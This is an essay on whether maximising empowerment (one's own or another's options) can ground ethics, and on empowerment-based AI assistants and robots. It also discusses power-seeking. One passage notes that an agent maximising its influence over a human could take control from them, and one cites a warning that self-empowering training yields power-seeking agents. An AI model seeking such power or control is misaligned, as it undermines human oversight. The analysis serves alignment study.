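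Gauthier accepted that animals and people born with severe disabilities fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit. His theory therefore cannot support the motivational claim.

### Whether people maximise empowerment

Perhaps evolution has already produced creatures that seek empowerment and also care for one another. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) treat having options as a sign of being prepared, and being prepared as a sign of future reproductive success. They hypothesise that evolved organisms, when they have no specific goal, behave as if they were maximising their empowerment.

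The largest test on people comes from Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023), in *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*. They analysed about 4.7 million moves by 29,493 players of *Little Alchemy 2*. A player begins with water, fire, earth and air and combines two elements at a time to make new ones, up to a total of 720. Only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations work, and the game gives no reward for finding them. The researchers measured an element's empowerment by how many others it could lead to, rather than by calculating a channel capacity.

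Players tended to use a new element right away if it could lead to many others. They were also more likely to keep playing after making such elements, whereas recent success by itself made them slightly more likely to stop. Brändle and colleagues also compared the combinations players chose with others they could have chosen. In a statistical model that included both motives, empowerment predicted these choices better than a preference for little-used elements, with coefficients of 0.38 and 0.22 respectively.

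Some of this could reflect a wish to find combinations that work. When the researchers compared only options that all worked or all failed, empowerment still had an effect, but its coefficient was 0.08. They acknowledge that other strategies, such as aiming to make a solar cell, might also explain the data.

Another experiment used two smaller games with the same hidden structure. In one, 97 people saw ordinary names and pictures. In the other, 98 people saw made-up words and scrambled pictures. Empowerment predicted choices in the first game (0.30) but had no positive effect in the second (−0.05). People apparently use what they know about the world to look for options, and without that knowledge they choose things they haven't tried yet.

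This is fairly good evidence that people like to open up possibilities when nothing else is at stake, but it isn't evidence about how they treat each other, because each person plays alone. The game's closest equivalent to another person is an element called "human", which is valuable because it leads to 83 other elements. Even if the hypothesis is true, it covers only organisms without a specific goal, so it doesn't apply to a mother who gets up at night to feed her baby.

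Cannell endorses the hypothesis and extends it, deriving curiosity, status-seeking and even fun from empowerment, but not altruism. He writes that empowerment cannot be the only value, because organisms would then never mate. He adds sexual attraction and related mechanisms for empathy, love and altruism, which align individuals with their family and allies. An agent that seeks only its own empowerment, he writes, "simply does not care". If he is right, the porter's sympathy for the dying man would have to come from these added mechanisms, and they would have to extend beyond family and allies, because the dying man is neither.

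## Whether valuing one's own freedom commits one to respecting others'

Suppose the porter has no such sympathy and walks past the door untroubled. According to the rational claim, he has still made a mistake by failing to see what follows from valuing his own freedom, and he could find it by examining his own beliefs. Of the attempts to say what follows, Heinz von Foerster's is the shortest and the closest to the literature on empowerment, and Alan Gewirth's is the most careful.

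### The man in the bowler hat

In his 1973 lecture, von Foerster argued that we invent the environment we perceive. A nerve cell signals how strong a stimulus is but not what caused it, so the brain has to construct colours, sounds and objects. He expected his listeners to accuse him of solipsism, the view that only one's own mind exists. He answered with a drawing of a man in a bowler hat who believes that he alone is real and everyone else is a figment of his imagination.

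The man must admit that some of these figments resemble him. Each of them may also insist on being the only reality, and a man in a bowler hat may be among the figments they imagine. Von Foerster applies what he calls the Principle of Relativity, which rejects a hypothesis that holds for each of two cases separately but not for both together. People on Earth and people on Venus can each believe that they live at the centre of the universe until they meet. The solipsist's claim fails in the same way once he allows a second mind like his own. Von Foerster concludes that neither is the centre and that reality is community. He then asks what this means for ethics and states his imperative to increase the number of choices, without explaining how he gets from one to the other.

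If two people each claim to be the only mind, at least one of them is wrong, but the man in the hat can reply that it is the other one. The Principle of Relativity rejects both claims, but von Foerster acknowledges that it is not logically necessary and that nobody can prove it. Anyone can reject it and go on believing that the world is his own dream. Von Foerster can therefore recommend his ethics, but he can't show that a person who values only his own freedom contradicts himself.

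Even if we accept the principle, it seems to support less than the imperative requires. It rules out "Only I exist", which can't be true of both A and B, but it allows "I have reason to increase my own choices", which can. A tyrant can recognise that other people have minds and plans of their own and still seek to increase only his own choices.

Since the imperative doesn't specify whose choices should increase, Salge and Polani can cite it as background to empowerment and take it to mean that an agent is better placed when it has many options. On this reading, A keeps B's door locked, but if everyone's choices count, she opens it. Von Foerster later told an interviewer that he should have addressed the rule to himself by name, as Dodig-Crnkovic recounts in *The Relation between Future State Maximization and von Foerster’s Ethical Imperative* (2020). In his 1991 lecture, he traced moral codes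 to people who tell others "thou shalt", and ethics to people who tell only themselves "I shall". The correction settles who must obey the rule, but not whether von Foerster should increase his own choices or his neighbour's.

Two of his other remarks help a little. In *Invitation to Recursioning*, Pangaro recalls that von Foerster disliked hearing "options" instead of "choices", because the word suggested a large number of arbitrary variations. He meant viable alternatives that lead to effective action, given one's goals, so the thousand shades of the bedside lamp would not count. Pangaro also quotes a dictum from 1972, "A is better off when B is better off." If this were always true, A would have a selfish reason to free B, and it would hardly matter whose choices the imperative was about. But it is false in the case of the key, where B's release leaves A slightly worse off. One can also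 take the dictum as a resolution to count B's gain as one's own, but someone who makes that resolution already cares about B.

Sweeting, in *Undeciding the Decidable*, objects that such a personal ethics gives limited help when people are in conflict or unequal. A and B are both in conflict and unequal. Dodig-Crnkovic adds that people need dialogue to work out which of the many available choices are good ones. Both points seem right, and each implies that we can decide little by counting choices.

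### Gewirth's argument

Gewirth tried to supply the steps that von Foerster left out. In *Reason and Morality* (1978) he starts from an agent who may be as selfish as you like, and argues that she contradicts herself unless she accepts that all agents have rights to freedom and well-being. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* reconstructs the argument in detail. In brief, each agent has to reason as follows:

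1. I act for purposes that I hold to be good.
2. I cannot expect to achieve any purpose without freedom and well-being, so I must hold that these are necessary goods.
3. I must therefore claim a right to them, which means that other people ought not to take them from me.
4. The sufficient ground of my claim is that I am an agent with purposes.
5. I must therefore accept that every agent has the same right.

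Gewirth argues from the agent's own point of view. He describes what she must accept, given judgements she can't avoid making whenever she acts, and his conclusion is also about what she must accept. He does not argue that people need freedom and therefore have a right to it, which would derive an "ought" from an "is", a step David Hume famously questioned. Gewirth thought a conclusion about what the agent must accept was enough for practical purposes, since a person who logically must accept that she ought to do something can hardly ask for a better reason to do it.

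If the argument works, it achieves a great deal. The right covers help as well as non-interference. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gewirth requires agents to help others to freedom and well-being when they can't secure these by their own efforts and the helper can do it at no comparable cost. The porter would have to fetch the nurse, since it would cost him a couple of minutes. The dying man qualifies as long as he is still an agent, and he has at least one purpose left, which is to be rid of the pain. (Beings that never had purposes of this kind raise a separate problem.)

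The claim that people act for purposes they hold to be good is easy to accept, because "good" here means only "worth achieving" by the agent's own standard. A burglar's purpose is good in this sense, and so is that of a glutton who knows he is ruining his health. A smoker who lights a cigarette while telling herself that she shouldn't is a harder case, but she must see some value in smoking it, or she wouldn't light it.

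The claim that agents need freedom and well-being is almost as easy to grant. By freedom Gewirth means control over one's behaviour through one's own unforced and informed choice, which violence, deception or addiction can destroy. He divides well-being into three levels. The most basic includes life, health, food, shelter and mental equilibrium. The next covers whatever keeps a person's capacity for action from shrinking, such as not being robbed, slandered or let down by a broken promise. The last covers whatever enlarges that capacity, such as education, income and self-esteem. There are exceptions, such as a woman who swallows poison in order to die and so needs her freedom only briefly. They are a problem for an argument about what every agent must accept, but the argument would still be remarkable if it held for everyone else.

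### From needing freedom to claiming a right to it

The difficult step is the agent's move from "I must have freedom" to "I have a right to it". Gewirth defends it with a proof by contradiction, which Pomona College's *Gewirth's Argument* (2021), an ethics course handout, breaks into small steps. If the agent denies that other people ought to leave her freedom alone, she must grant that they may take it away, and so that it is permissible for her to be without it. This contradicts her earlier claim that she must have it. In a later response to commentators, Gewirth repeated that every agent must hold that she has these rights "on pain of contradiction".

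Bernard Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), questioned whether valuing one's own freedom commits one to respecting other people's. He argued that permitting others to interfere is laying down a rule, just as forbidding them is, and that someone who simply wants to keep her freedom need not lay down rules for anybody. She can protect it by practical means, such as locking her door or getting a guard dog. Williams recalled the nineteenth-century egoist Max Stirner's remark that a man who strikes down an attacking tiger defends himself and not his right.

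Even an agent who has views about what others are permitted to do can need something desperately without thinking that others must let her have it. In an example that ancient writers credit to the philosopher Carneades, two shipwrecked sailors swim towards a plank that will hold only one. Each needs the plank, because without it he will never do anything again, but each can also think that the other does no wrong in trying to reach it first. Hobbes believed that without a government everyone would be in this position, at liberty to do whatever they judged necessary to stay alive but with no claim that others should hold back.

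B's position in the locked room supports the same conclusion. If a landslide had blocked her door, she would need to get out just as much, but she would not claim a right against the landslide. Gewirth could correctly reply that A, unlike a landslide, can respond to claims. But this means that when B says A ought to let her out, she is relying on some view about what people owe one another, which her need alone doesn't justify.

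Deryck Beyleveld, Gewirth's most thorough defender, attributes such objections to misunderstandings of the argument's method and logic in *The Dialectical Necessity of Morality* (1991). On his reading, the right the agent first claims is only prudential. She claims it for the sake of her own purposes and from her own point of view, and she need not suppose that anyone else will see a reason to respect it. If she takes her purposes at all seriously, she can't be indifferent to people who would thwart every one of them, so she must oppose interference with her freedom whatever else she wants.

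This is a good answer to anyone who imagines an agent who doesn't mind losing her freedom. But Williams's agent minds a great deal and fights back, while still making no claim about what others owe her. Beyleveld can say that a prudential right amounts to no more than opposing interference in this way. The agent then has to accept that she has such a right, but so far this commits her to very little.

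### From one agent's right to everyone's

A might try to avoid the conclusion by basing her right on something narrower, such as being unusually clever or having the key, so that she would not have to grant it to B. Gewirth asks in reply whether she would give up the claim if she turned out to be of average intelligence or lost the key. She would still need her freedom just as much, so she would have to go on claiming the right. Being an agent must therefore be enough to ground it. This reply is convincing, since her cleverness is irrelevant if she claims the right because she needs her freedom.

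Whether B now has a right that A must respect depends on what A claimed for herself. If she claimed that everyone has reason to respect her freedom because she is an agent, she must say the same of B, and Gewirth's argument succeeds. But A's prudential claim was only that her own purposes require others to leave her free. Applied to everyone, it becomes the claim that each agent's purposes require others to leave that agent free. A can fully accept that B's purposes require an open door and still keep B locked in.

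Beyleveld's defence is that A may not change her point of view partway through the argument. If she holds, from her own point of view, that being an agent is enough for having the right, then from that point of view B has it too, and A must act accordingly. This would settle the matter if A had started by thinking that the freedom of agents as such deserves protection, but she had no need to think so. She wanted her own freedom protected, rather than B's, because hers was the freedom she had to act with. Defenders of Gewirth still dispute this, but it seems that A can avoid the strong claim without contradiction, and that the weak one doesn't oblige her to open the door.

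### Good for me and good for anyone to promote

Other attempts to get from one's own freedom to everyone's run into the same difficulty, which moral philosophers describe by distinguishing agent-relative from agent-neutral reasons. A reason is agent-relative if a full statement of it has to refer to the person who has it. For example, a father has a reason to attend his daughter's school play that other people in the town don't share. A reason is agent-neutral if it applies to anyone. If a child is drowning in a canal, every passer-by has a reason to want her rescued. Thomas Nagel made the distinction central to *The View from Nowhere* (1986).

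Let R(x, y) mean that x has a reason to protect or increase y's options. There are then two principles that A could adopt, and each of them applies to every agent without naming anybody:

Agent-relative: for every x, R(x, x).

Agent-neutral: for every x and every y, R(x, y).

A begins with R(A, A), the claim that she has a reason to look after her own options, because she values them. If she is consistent and can find no relevant difference between herself and others, she must accept the agent-relative principle that each person has a reason to look after their own options. This does not imply the agent-neutral principle that everyone has a reason to look after everyone's options, although the agent-neutral principle does imply the agent-relative one. To reach the agent-neutral principle, A needs the further premise that her options are worth promoting no matter who is in a position to promote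 them.

Without that premise, A has a reason to keep the door locked and B has a reason to steal the key, and each can admit that the other is reasoning correctly. Similarly, chess players each think that both have a reason to win, but neither feels any pressure to help the other do so. Under the agent-neutral principle, by contrast, A would also have reason to care about B's large gain, and B about A's small loss.

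The formula for empowerment is agent-relative. It applies to every creature alike, but each creature that follows it seeks only its own empowerment.

Most people are less careful than A about what they claim. Samuel Johnson asked in 1775 why the loudest yelps for liberty came from the drivers of slaves. His question had force because the American colonists had claimed liberty as something owed to human beings, which their slaves were too, and not just said that they would prefer to govern themselves. In a milder case, a woman whose brother locks her in the garage as a joke will probably tell him that he had no business doing it. If he asks why, she may say that she is a person, which is a reason that applies to him and everyone else too.

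The demand for consistency therefore has some force against anyone who already resents being pushed around and thinks the resentment justified, as nearly all of us do. It extends one person's moral complaint to others who could make the same complaint. It has much less force against an agent who has never made one. If A only calculates which position of the door gives her more bits of empowerment, she can be ruthless without denying B anything she has claimed for herself.

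### Korsgaard's route through shared reasons

Christine Korsgaard acknowledges this gap in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). She grants that consistency can make me admit that your humanity matters to you just as mine matters to me, but that it can't by itself make me share your reasons. She therefore looks for the missing premise in the nature of reasons.

Korsgaard's argument begins with the ability to reflect. A person who wants something can step back and ask whether the desire gives her a reason to act. If she decides to train as a nurse, she treats this as worth doing. According to Korsgaard, the career is worth pursuing because it matters to someone who can set her own ends, not because it has worth independently of her. In pursuing it, she therefore implicitly treats her capacity to set ends and act for reasons, which Korsgaard calls her humanity, as a source of value.

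To get from valuing her own humanity to valuing other people's, Korsgaard borrows from Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that no language could be understood by only one person. She argues that reasons are likewise public, so people can share them and reason together. In her example, you are tormenting a stranger, who calls out to ask how you would like it if someone did that to you. You can carry on, but not quite as before, because you have heard the words as a reason and can't go back to hearing them as noise. Von Foerster similarly suggested in 1991 that because René Descartes published "I think, therefore I am" for the benefit of readers, he should in fairness have concluded "therefore we are".

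Speaking to people means treating them as beings who can follow reasons, but the writer of a ransom note does that too. He knows exactly how much the parents want their child back, relies on them to draw the right conclusion, and uses their reason against them. Korsgaard could say that he is manipulating the parents, not reasoning with them. That describes well what is wrong with him, but it doesn't show that he contradicts himself. Reasons may be public only in the sense that anyone can understand them, whereas the argument needs them to be public in the sense that everyone has to act on them.

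The example of the tormented stranger may be better evidence about psychology than about logic. Most people find it hard to keep hurting someone who asks them that question. A porter who could would be unusual, and perhaps frightening, but it isn't clear that he would be irrational.

Korsgaard later widened the argument in *Fellow Creatures* (2018). She starts from the fact that we pursue things like food, warmth and relief from pain because they are good for us, and argues that in doing so we treat our own good as something others also have reason to respect. We do this because we are creatures for whom things can go well or badly, and not only because we are rational, since most of these things would be good for us even if we couldn't reason about them. Things can also go well or badly for a cow, so Korsgaard concludes that people must treat her as an end in herself, even though she can't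 take part in making moral laws.

A critic can give the familiar reply that someone who pursues what is good for her need only think that it is good for her. If the argument succeeds, however, it covers the man in the hospice. He matters because things are going very badly for him, regardless of how few choices he has left. Korsgaard extends moral concern by basing it on how things go for a creature rather than on its options, and things can go well or badly even for a creature with hardly any options.

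### What Gewirth adds to freedom

Nagel also thought it easier to generalise from one's own case to everyone's for pain than for most desires. If a man badly wants to climb Kilimanjaro, he has a strong reason to try, but others have little or no reason to care whether he reaches the top. By contrast, Nagel held that someone in severe pain can recognise the pain as bad whoever has it, so anyone has a reason to want it to stop. He was willing to say something similar about very general goods such as liberty and access to opportunities. An egoist can reject both claims, but it is harder to believe that a stranger's agony matters only to the stranger than to believe the same about the stranger's wish to climb a mountain.

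Gewirth, too, asks for more than freedom. He lists well-being separately because an agent with every option open to her can still achieve nothing if she is starving or delirious. So even if every step of his argument were sound, it would not have derived concern for others from options alone. But he values well-being for what it contributes to successful action, and this fits the hospice case somewhat awkwardly, since morphine might leave the man less able to act than the pain does. A follower of Gewirth can reasonably answer that the man's one remaining purpose is to be free of the pain, and that the nurse would achieve it for him. However, that answer depends on what the man wants and hardly at all on how much he can do.

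Gewirth's freedom also differs from empowerment. It means directing one's own behaviour without force or deception, and having more possible outcomes does not make up for losing it. If A enlarged the locked room from four cells to thirty-two, B would have 5 bits of empowerment, one more than if A opened the door instead, but A would still be keeping her locked in.

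## Agents built to maximise another's empowerment

Gewirth and Korsgaard tried to show A that she already has a reason to respect B's freedom. An engineer who builds A can skip the argument and make B's empowerment her goal. A still chooses only her own actions, but she now scores each situation by

max I(B's actions; B's later perceptions),

where the maximum ranges over every mixture of actions that B could choose. This is the usual formula with B's actions and perceptions in place of A's, and A's behaviour affects the score only by changing what B could do. Several groups of researchers have built agents with such a goal, and two of them have tried the idea out on people.

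### Three quantities for three laws

Isaac Asimov's fictional robots obey three laws. A robot must not injure a human being or let one come to harm through inaction. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with that law, and it must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with the first two laws. Salge and Polani expected most people to agree with the sentiment, but in 2017 no robot could reliably tell what counted as harm. Language models now handle such words far better, but people, including lawyers, still disagree about what "harm" covers. Several of Asimov's stories depend on loopholes that his robots find in the laws. Salge and Polani proposed replacing each verbal law with a channel capacity.

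| Quantity | Whose actions | Whose perceptions | Law it stands in for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot empowerment | The robot's | The robot's | Protect yourself |
| Human empowerment | The human's | The human's | Do not harm humans or let them come to harm |
| Human-to-robot transfer empowerment | The human's | The robot's | Obey |

The robot does the choosing in every row, including the two that measure what the human's actions can bring about.

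Maximising robot empowerment keeps the robot in working order, because a broken robot has no empowerment, but gives it no particular reason to stay near people. Salge and Polani simulated a robot with a safety mechanism that switches it off whenever a human comes within a fixed distance. The robot's empowerment is zero within that distance and low just beyond it, since the human might step closer. If the robot can predict where the human is heading, it can stay closer when it is behind her. They also describe a physical robot from 2013 that followed a person while trying to keep its own empowerment high. It kept clear of walls and avoided a narrow passage that separated it from the person. Its designers had separately programmed it to follow the person, so that behaviour did not come from empowerment.

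Human empowerment gives the robot a reason to attend to the human. In the main example, a laser blocks a human's way but doesn't damage the robot, which can stop the beam with its body. Salge and Polani calculated the human's empowerment for every place the robot might stand. Her empowerment was highest where the robot shielded her from the laser so that she could walk past, and low where the robot stood right beside her and got in her way. When the robot was far from her, its position made no difference. The robot has a reason to block the beam only while the human is close enough to get past it within the time horizon used to calculate her empowerment. If she goes to the other end of the room, the robot loses that reason, even if she intends to come back in an hour.

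### Obedience without orders

Transfer empowerment measures how much the human's actions can affect what the robot later perceives. Salge and Polani added it to stop the robot from drifting away. In the simulation with the safety mechanism, transfer empowerment was slightly higher in a ring around the human at the shutdown distance, because she could stop the robot or let it continue by taking a step. In another version, the robot copied her movements whenever it could see her. Transfer empowerment was then highest farther away, where she could steer the robot without coming close enough to switch it off. Salge and Polani use "operational proximity" to mean being within reach of someone's influence, which need not involve being physically near.

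The robot can raise the quantity further by responding to her actions reliably, but the calculation does not specify which response should follow which action. A waiter who always brought tea when customers asked for coffee, and coffee when they asked for tea, would score as well as one who got the orders right. Salge and Polani expect people to learn whatever pattern the robot settles into and use it as a language of gestures. Regular customers would probably learn the waiter's pattern, but he would not seem obedient to new ones.

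The direction of the channel matters too. For the companion that fled, the channel ran from the companion to the player. Salge and Polani usually prefer the opposite direction, because when two agents can control the same thing, one may gain control at the other's expense. In their simulation, the robot's empowerment begins to fall in the same ring where the human gains influence over its position. A robot that maximised its influence on the human would have an incentive to take control away from them.

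### The companion that saved itself first

Each quantity gives sensible results on its own in these small scenes, but a robot needs to act on all of them. In a dungeon game that Guckelsberger and Salge designed in 2016, two enemies threaten a companion and the player at once. The companion chooses its moves using a weighted sum of forms of empowerment, looking two steps ahead. It gets itself out of danger first, since a hit would kill it but not the player, who has more health. It then rescues the player and finally deals with the threat to itself.

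Asimov's laws forbid this order. Salge and Polani defend it by arguing that the player might sensibly give up a little health to keep a companion. They add that if human empowerment always came first, the other quantities would never affect the decision, because almost any choice changes human empowerment slightly. They imagine a robot that can save every peaceful robot on earth by scratching one person. A strict reading of the laws forbids the scratch, which seems absurd.

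A weighted sum avoids that result, but someone has to choose the weights. Salge and Polani would prefer not to, and they conjecture that human empowerment alone would be enough if the robot looked far enough ahead. A destroyed robot cannot protect anyone later, and a robot that ignores people's signals does little to extend what they can do. Self-preservation and responsiveness might therefore follow from concern with the human's long-term options, and the injuries that the surviving robots later prevent would justify the scratch.

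This is plausible for a useful robot, but they offer no test of it, and it relies on calculating over long horizons, which they find hardest because the computing needed grows dramatically with the horizon. By their own account, the method suits immediate dangers such as a bullet or a fall into a pit. Environmental laws limit what people may do now in order to prevent damage later. A robot would need a vastly longer horizon to take that benefit into account, because over a short one it would detect only the restrictions.

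Before any weighing begins, the robot has to recognise which thing in the room is the human, what she can do and what she perceives. If its designers model her as perceiving only her own position, the robot will protect her ability to move about. If they include what she sees, it may also protect her access to different views. The calculation also fixes each sequence of actions in advance, so it cannot represent two agents who respond to each other as they go along. Salge and Polani acknowledge all these limits. Heitzig and Potham add that this approach does not account for people's limited rationality, measure whether they can attain goals, or provide a way to combine the empowerment of several people.

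### Helping someone whose goal is unknown

Other-directed empowerment is attractive in practice because a helper can pursue it without knowing what the other person wants. In *AvE* ("Assistance via Empowerment"), Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) give the example of a robot that operates four doors. If it guesses which door a person is heading for, it may open the wrong one. A robot that instead raises her empowerment opens two doors. It leaves the third shut because she would not fit through it, and the fourth because it leads to the same place as one of the open ones.

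They compared the two approaches in a simulated grid where heavy blocks trap a person. An assistant can move the blocks and see where she is, but does not know which cell she wants to reach. One kind of assistant infers her goal from her movements. The other moves blocks to increase the number of distinct arrangements she and the blocks could end up in. The table gives the share of 100 trials in which she reached her goal and the average number of steps in the successful trials.

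| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Considers two goals, including the right one | 100% (4.35 steps) | 100% (2.57 steps) |
| Considers two goals, neither of them right | 92% (4.51 steps) | 55% (3.3 steps) |
| Considers every cell a possible goal | 90% (4.35 steps) | 50% (2.27 steps) |
| Maximises the person's empowerment | 100% (5.24 steps) | 100% (4.8 steps) |

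The assistants that guessed the simulated person's goal failed when they put a block on the cell she wanted. She then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no new information, and neither did anything useful for the rest of the trial. The empowering assistant always succeeded but took longer, and it did worse than an assistant given a short list of possible goals that included the right one. Du and colleagues conclude that inferring the goal is better when the assistant can do so accurately.

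They then asked 20 people to play *Lunar Lander*, a video game in which the player has to land a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot could override the player's controls. Both versions of the copilot learned from rewards for landing in the right place, though neither could see where that was. One version also received a small bonus for being in states from which ten random continuations ended in widely scattered positions. This scatter is an easily computed substitute for empowerment, though Du and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't an accurate measure. Each person played 50 rounds with each copilot, without knowing how they differed.

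With the bonus, players landed successfully 33% of the time, compared with 17% without it (p < 0.0001). They also agreed more strongly that the copilot had made parts of the task easier (an average of 6.4 out of 7, against 5.55). They rated their own control over the lander at 4.7 with the bonus and 3.6 without it, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of questions. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that the bonus helped people land than that it made them feel in control.

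When the bonus was too large, the copilot tended to override the player and hover, because a craft hovering steadily can still go in any direction, while landing ends the game. The copilot was useful because its designers had also rewarded it for landing. If they had rewarded it only for keeping the craft controllable, it would have stopped players from landing, which was their task.

### A leader and a programmer

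Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2022), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, replaced the person with another artificial agent, the leader. They rewarded a helper for giving the leader more choice, for example by increasing the number of states the leader could reach, which is close to raising its empowerment. The helper never received any information about the leader's goal.

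In one scenario, much like the case of A and B, the helper learned to open a door for the leader. In another, which had a dead end, it failed by blocking the leader. Few states can be reached from a dead end, so a helper that counts reachable states has little reason to let the leader into one, even if the leader's goal is at the far end. Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested their helpers in a foraging task and a game of tag, and judged them by how much reward the leader obtained. The helpers did about as well as agents trained explicitly to cooperate, and in some cases better. This is impressive, given that they knew less, but the leader could not do well in these tasks without help. It would be useful to know how often such a helper gets in the way of a leader that doesn't need help.

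The best evidence from actual users comes from *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, which tests an assistant that suggests code while a programmer types. An ordinary assistant may start a long block of code well and then make a wrong assumption, which the programmer has to find and fix. The researchers trained theirs to fill in the predictable parts and stop where the programmer has a decision to make. If she has begun a loop over a list of names, the next few characters may be obvious, but she has to decide what the program should do with a name that appears twice.

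To produce training examples, the researchers took solutions to 4,138 programming problems, cut each one off at a random point and used a language model to estimate how probable the continuation was. They kept the longest stretch whose total probability stayed above a cutoff. A different language model had written all the solutions, so the assistant learned what is predictable in machine-written code, although the researchers then tested it with people.

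In the main study, 18 people each worked on one of two Python problems, first alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. The comparison assistant used the same model without the extra training, and its suggestions were limited to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). Fourteen participants (78%) said they would enjoy using the empowering assistant more (p = 0.015). That p-value matches a one-sided test; a two-sided test would give about 0.03. A smaller majority, 61%, found its suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance (p = 0.24).

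Participants accepted 8.08% of the empowering assistant's suggestions and 6.18% of the other assistant's. The first rate is 31% higher, but people still ignored more than nine in ten suggestions from either. They also deleted less of what they had accepted from the empowering assistant, about 10 characters per suggestion instead of 13. It made about 208 suggestions per person, averaging 44 characters, while the other made 333, averaging 82. The researchers think participants preferred the empowering assistant because it left the decisions to them. Participants may also just have liked being interrupted less, and the study can't separate these explanations.

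A simulation in which other language models played the programmer gives some reason to think that the empowering assistant's advantage doesn't come only from keeping its suggestions short. On 554 problems, one model solved 17.6% with the empowering assistant and 7% with the best of the alternative assistants built on the same model, some of which also made short suggestions. With a different model as the programmer, the figures were 28.2% and 17%. All the problems came from programming competitions, and the researchers caution that everyday code often looks different.

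The cutoff raises the same problem as the horizon did in the pendulum experiments. In the first of these simulations, the assistant learned from stretches with a total probability of at least 80%. The researchers lowered the cutoff to about 6% for the study with people, because participants in a pilot study tended to prefer the result. It is reasonable to tune a product to its users' taste, but this means that people's preferences had already helped to decide how much the assistant should write before the researchers asked participants in the main study which assistant they preferred.

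None of these experiments measured welfare. Du and colleagues counted arrivals and landings and asked players for their opinions, Franzmeyer and colleagues added up a program's rewards, and the coding study recorded which suggestions people accepted and which assistant they would rather use. For a short task that someone has agreed to do, success and preference are fairly good signs that the help was useful. They are weaker evidence about help that lasts for years and changes what a person wants or can do alone. In every test, the researchers could also recognise success because they had set the task themselves. Vivek Myers and colleagues published a theorem in 2024 on the more general question of whether more options should help a person whose goals nobody knows.

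### Who chose B?

If A's designer tells her to maximise B's empowerment, she unlocks the door, because B gains 2 bits and her own loss of 0.19 bits no longer counts. She would also unlock it if her goal included both agents' empowerment, provided that a bit of B's counted for at least a tenth as much as a bit of her own. But with B's empowerment as her only goal, A is as one-sided as she was when she cared only about her own. She would shut herself in a cupboard permanently to add a seventeenth cell to B's sixteen, a gain of only 0.09 bits for B.

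Like Cannell's two artificial agents, the selfish A and the helpful A need differ only in whose empowerment the designer told them to maximise. The formula measures how many options a given being has, but it doesn't specify which being to choose. If the designer had chosen the landlord who locked B in, A would have kept the door shut if freeing B might reduce the landlord's options. A hospice porter built to maximise the owner's empowerment could ignore the dying man just as a selfish porter could. Helping the chosen person may also reduce other people's options, as happened to a bystander in the simulations in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025).

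To calculate the human's empowerment, the robot must represent what she can perceive and do, which Salge and Polani loosely call a "proto-empathetic" perspective. This kind of understanding can make an agent better at both helping and harming, and the designer decides which the agent does. A good torturer also understands his victim's situation, and the game enemies that Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius designed in 2018 used the player's empowerment in order to reduce it.

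*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* acknowledges the same point in its ethics statement, which warns that someone could train an assistant to empower itself and so produce a general power-seeking agent. The researchers add that their methods don't pose this risk because they focus on collaboration between people and machines. That describes their work fairly, but the safeguard is their decision to train the assistant to empower people rather than itself.

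Everyone's concern for others comes from somewhere, and its origin doesn't seem to count against it. Evolution and upbringing gave a mother her love for her child, and we don't think less of it for that reason. Similarly, A's help is just as useful to B even though an engineer arranged it, and if A could care about anyone, her care might be genuine. But explaining how A came to have her goal doesn't justify it. The engineer may have excellent reasons for naming B, such as that B is suffering, or that locking her up was unjust. Those reasons can't come from the formula, since he could have named the landlord without making any mistake in the mathematics.

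Salge and Polani suggest that designers choose human beings as the ones whose empowerment a robot should maximise because people build robots largely to increase their own options. This is probably true of many robots, and it explains why a manufacturer would build one that serves its customers. However, the explanation relies on people seeking their own empowerment, and such people had no reason to help the man in the hospice.

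Their conjecture about long horizons is that a robot maximising a human's long-term options would look after itself because she will need it later. The robot's concern for itself would therefore derive from her empowerment and last only while it was useful to her. Once a newer model could do all its work and the old one only took up space, the robot would have no reason to avoid being scrapped. If a robot's concern for humans were derived from its own empowerment in the same way, it would have reason to protect them only while they were useful to it.

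## Why more options should help a person whose goals are unknown

Suppose the engineer has chosen B and wants to help her for her own sake. He still needs a reason to give her more options rather than more sleep or better company. The usual reason is that he doesn't know what she wants, and she is more likely to get it, whatever it is, if she can reach more states of the world. If this argument works, it supports the substitution claim by explaining why someone who already cares about B would promote her options.

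### Adding options and exchanging them

For one kind of help, the argument needs hardly any assumptions. Let S be the set of outcomes B can reach now, S′ a larger set that includes all of S, and u(s) the value she places on outcome s. Then, whatever u is,

max u(s) over S′ ≥ max u(s) over S,

because the best outcome in S is still available in S′. Unlocking B's door is help of this kind, provided that she can go back to her own room and shut the door whenever she likes. A can therefore unlock it without knowing whether B wants to leave.

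More options do not always help. A shopkeeper whose safe opens only on a timer has less to fear from robbers than one who can open it at any moment. A recovering gambler may be worse off when a casino opens next door. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin argued in *Is More Choice Better than Less?* (1982) that new choices can bring responsibilities and social pressure that people would rather avoid. A commenter on *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* adds that someone might prefer less power because she expects it to corrupt her, or because she would hate to be able to destroy the sun with a typing error.

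But most help adds some options and removes others. A scholarship abroad opens up several careers but rules out evenings with a grandmother who won't live much longer. When neither set of outcomes includes the other, the inequality doesn't apply, and the larger set may lack the one thing the person wants. A helper who still prefers the larger set must be assuming something about which goals the person is likely to have.

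### Cannell's convergence argument

Cannell asks readers what they would like to become in a thousand years. Their answers will differ, but he suspects that nearly all of them would like more health, wealth and knowledge in the meantime. Agents with very different final goals can use the same means, so their early plans look alike, which researchers call instrumental convergence. Cannell concludes that a helper can aim at the shared part of the plan and leave the final goals to the person.

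In the comments he puts the idea in symbols. Let V(w_t) be how much a person values the state of the world at time t, P(w_t) her power in that state, and γ the discount rate, as in the power-seeking theorems. He claims that, for a wide class of values, as γ approaches 1,

the plan that maximises Σ γᵗ P(w_t) ≈ the plan that maximises Σ γᵗ V(w_t).

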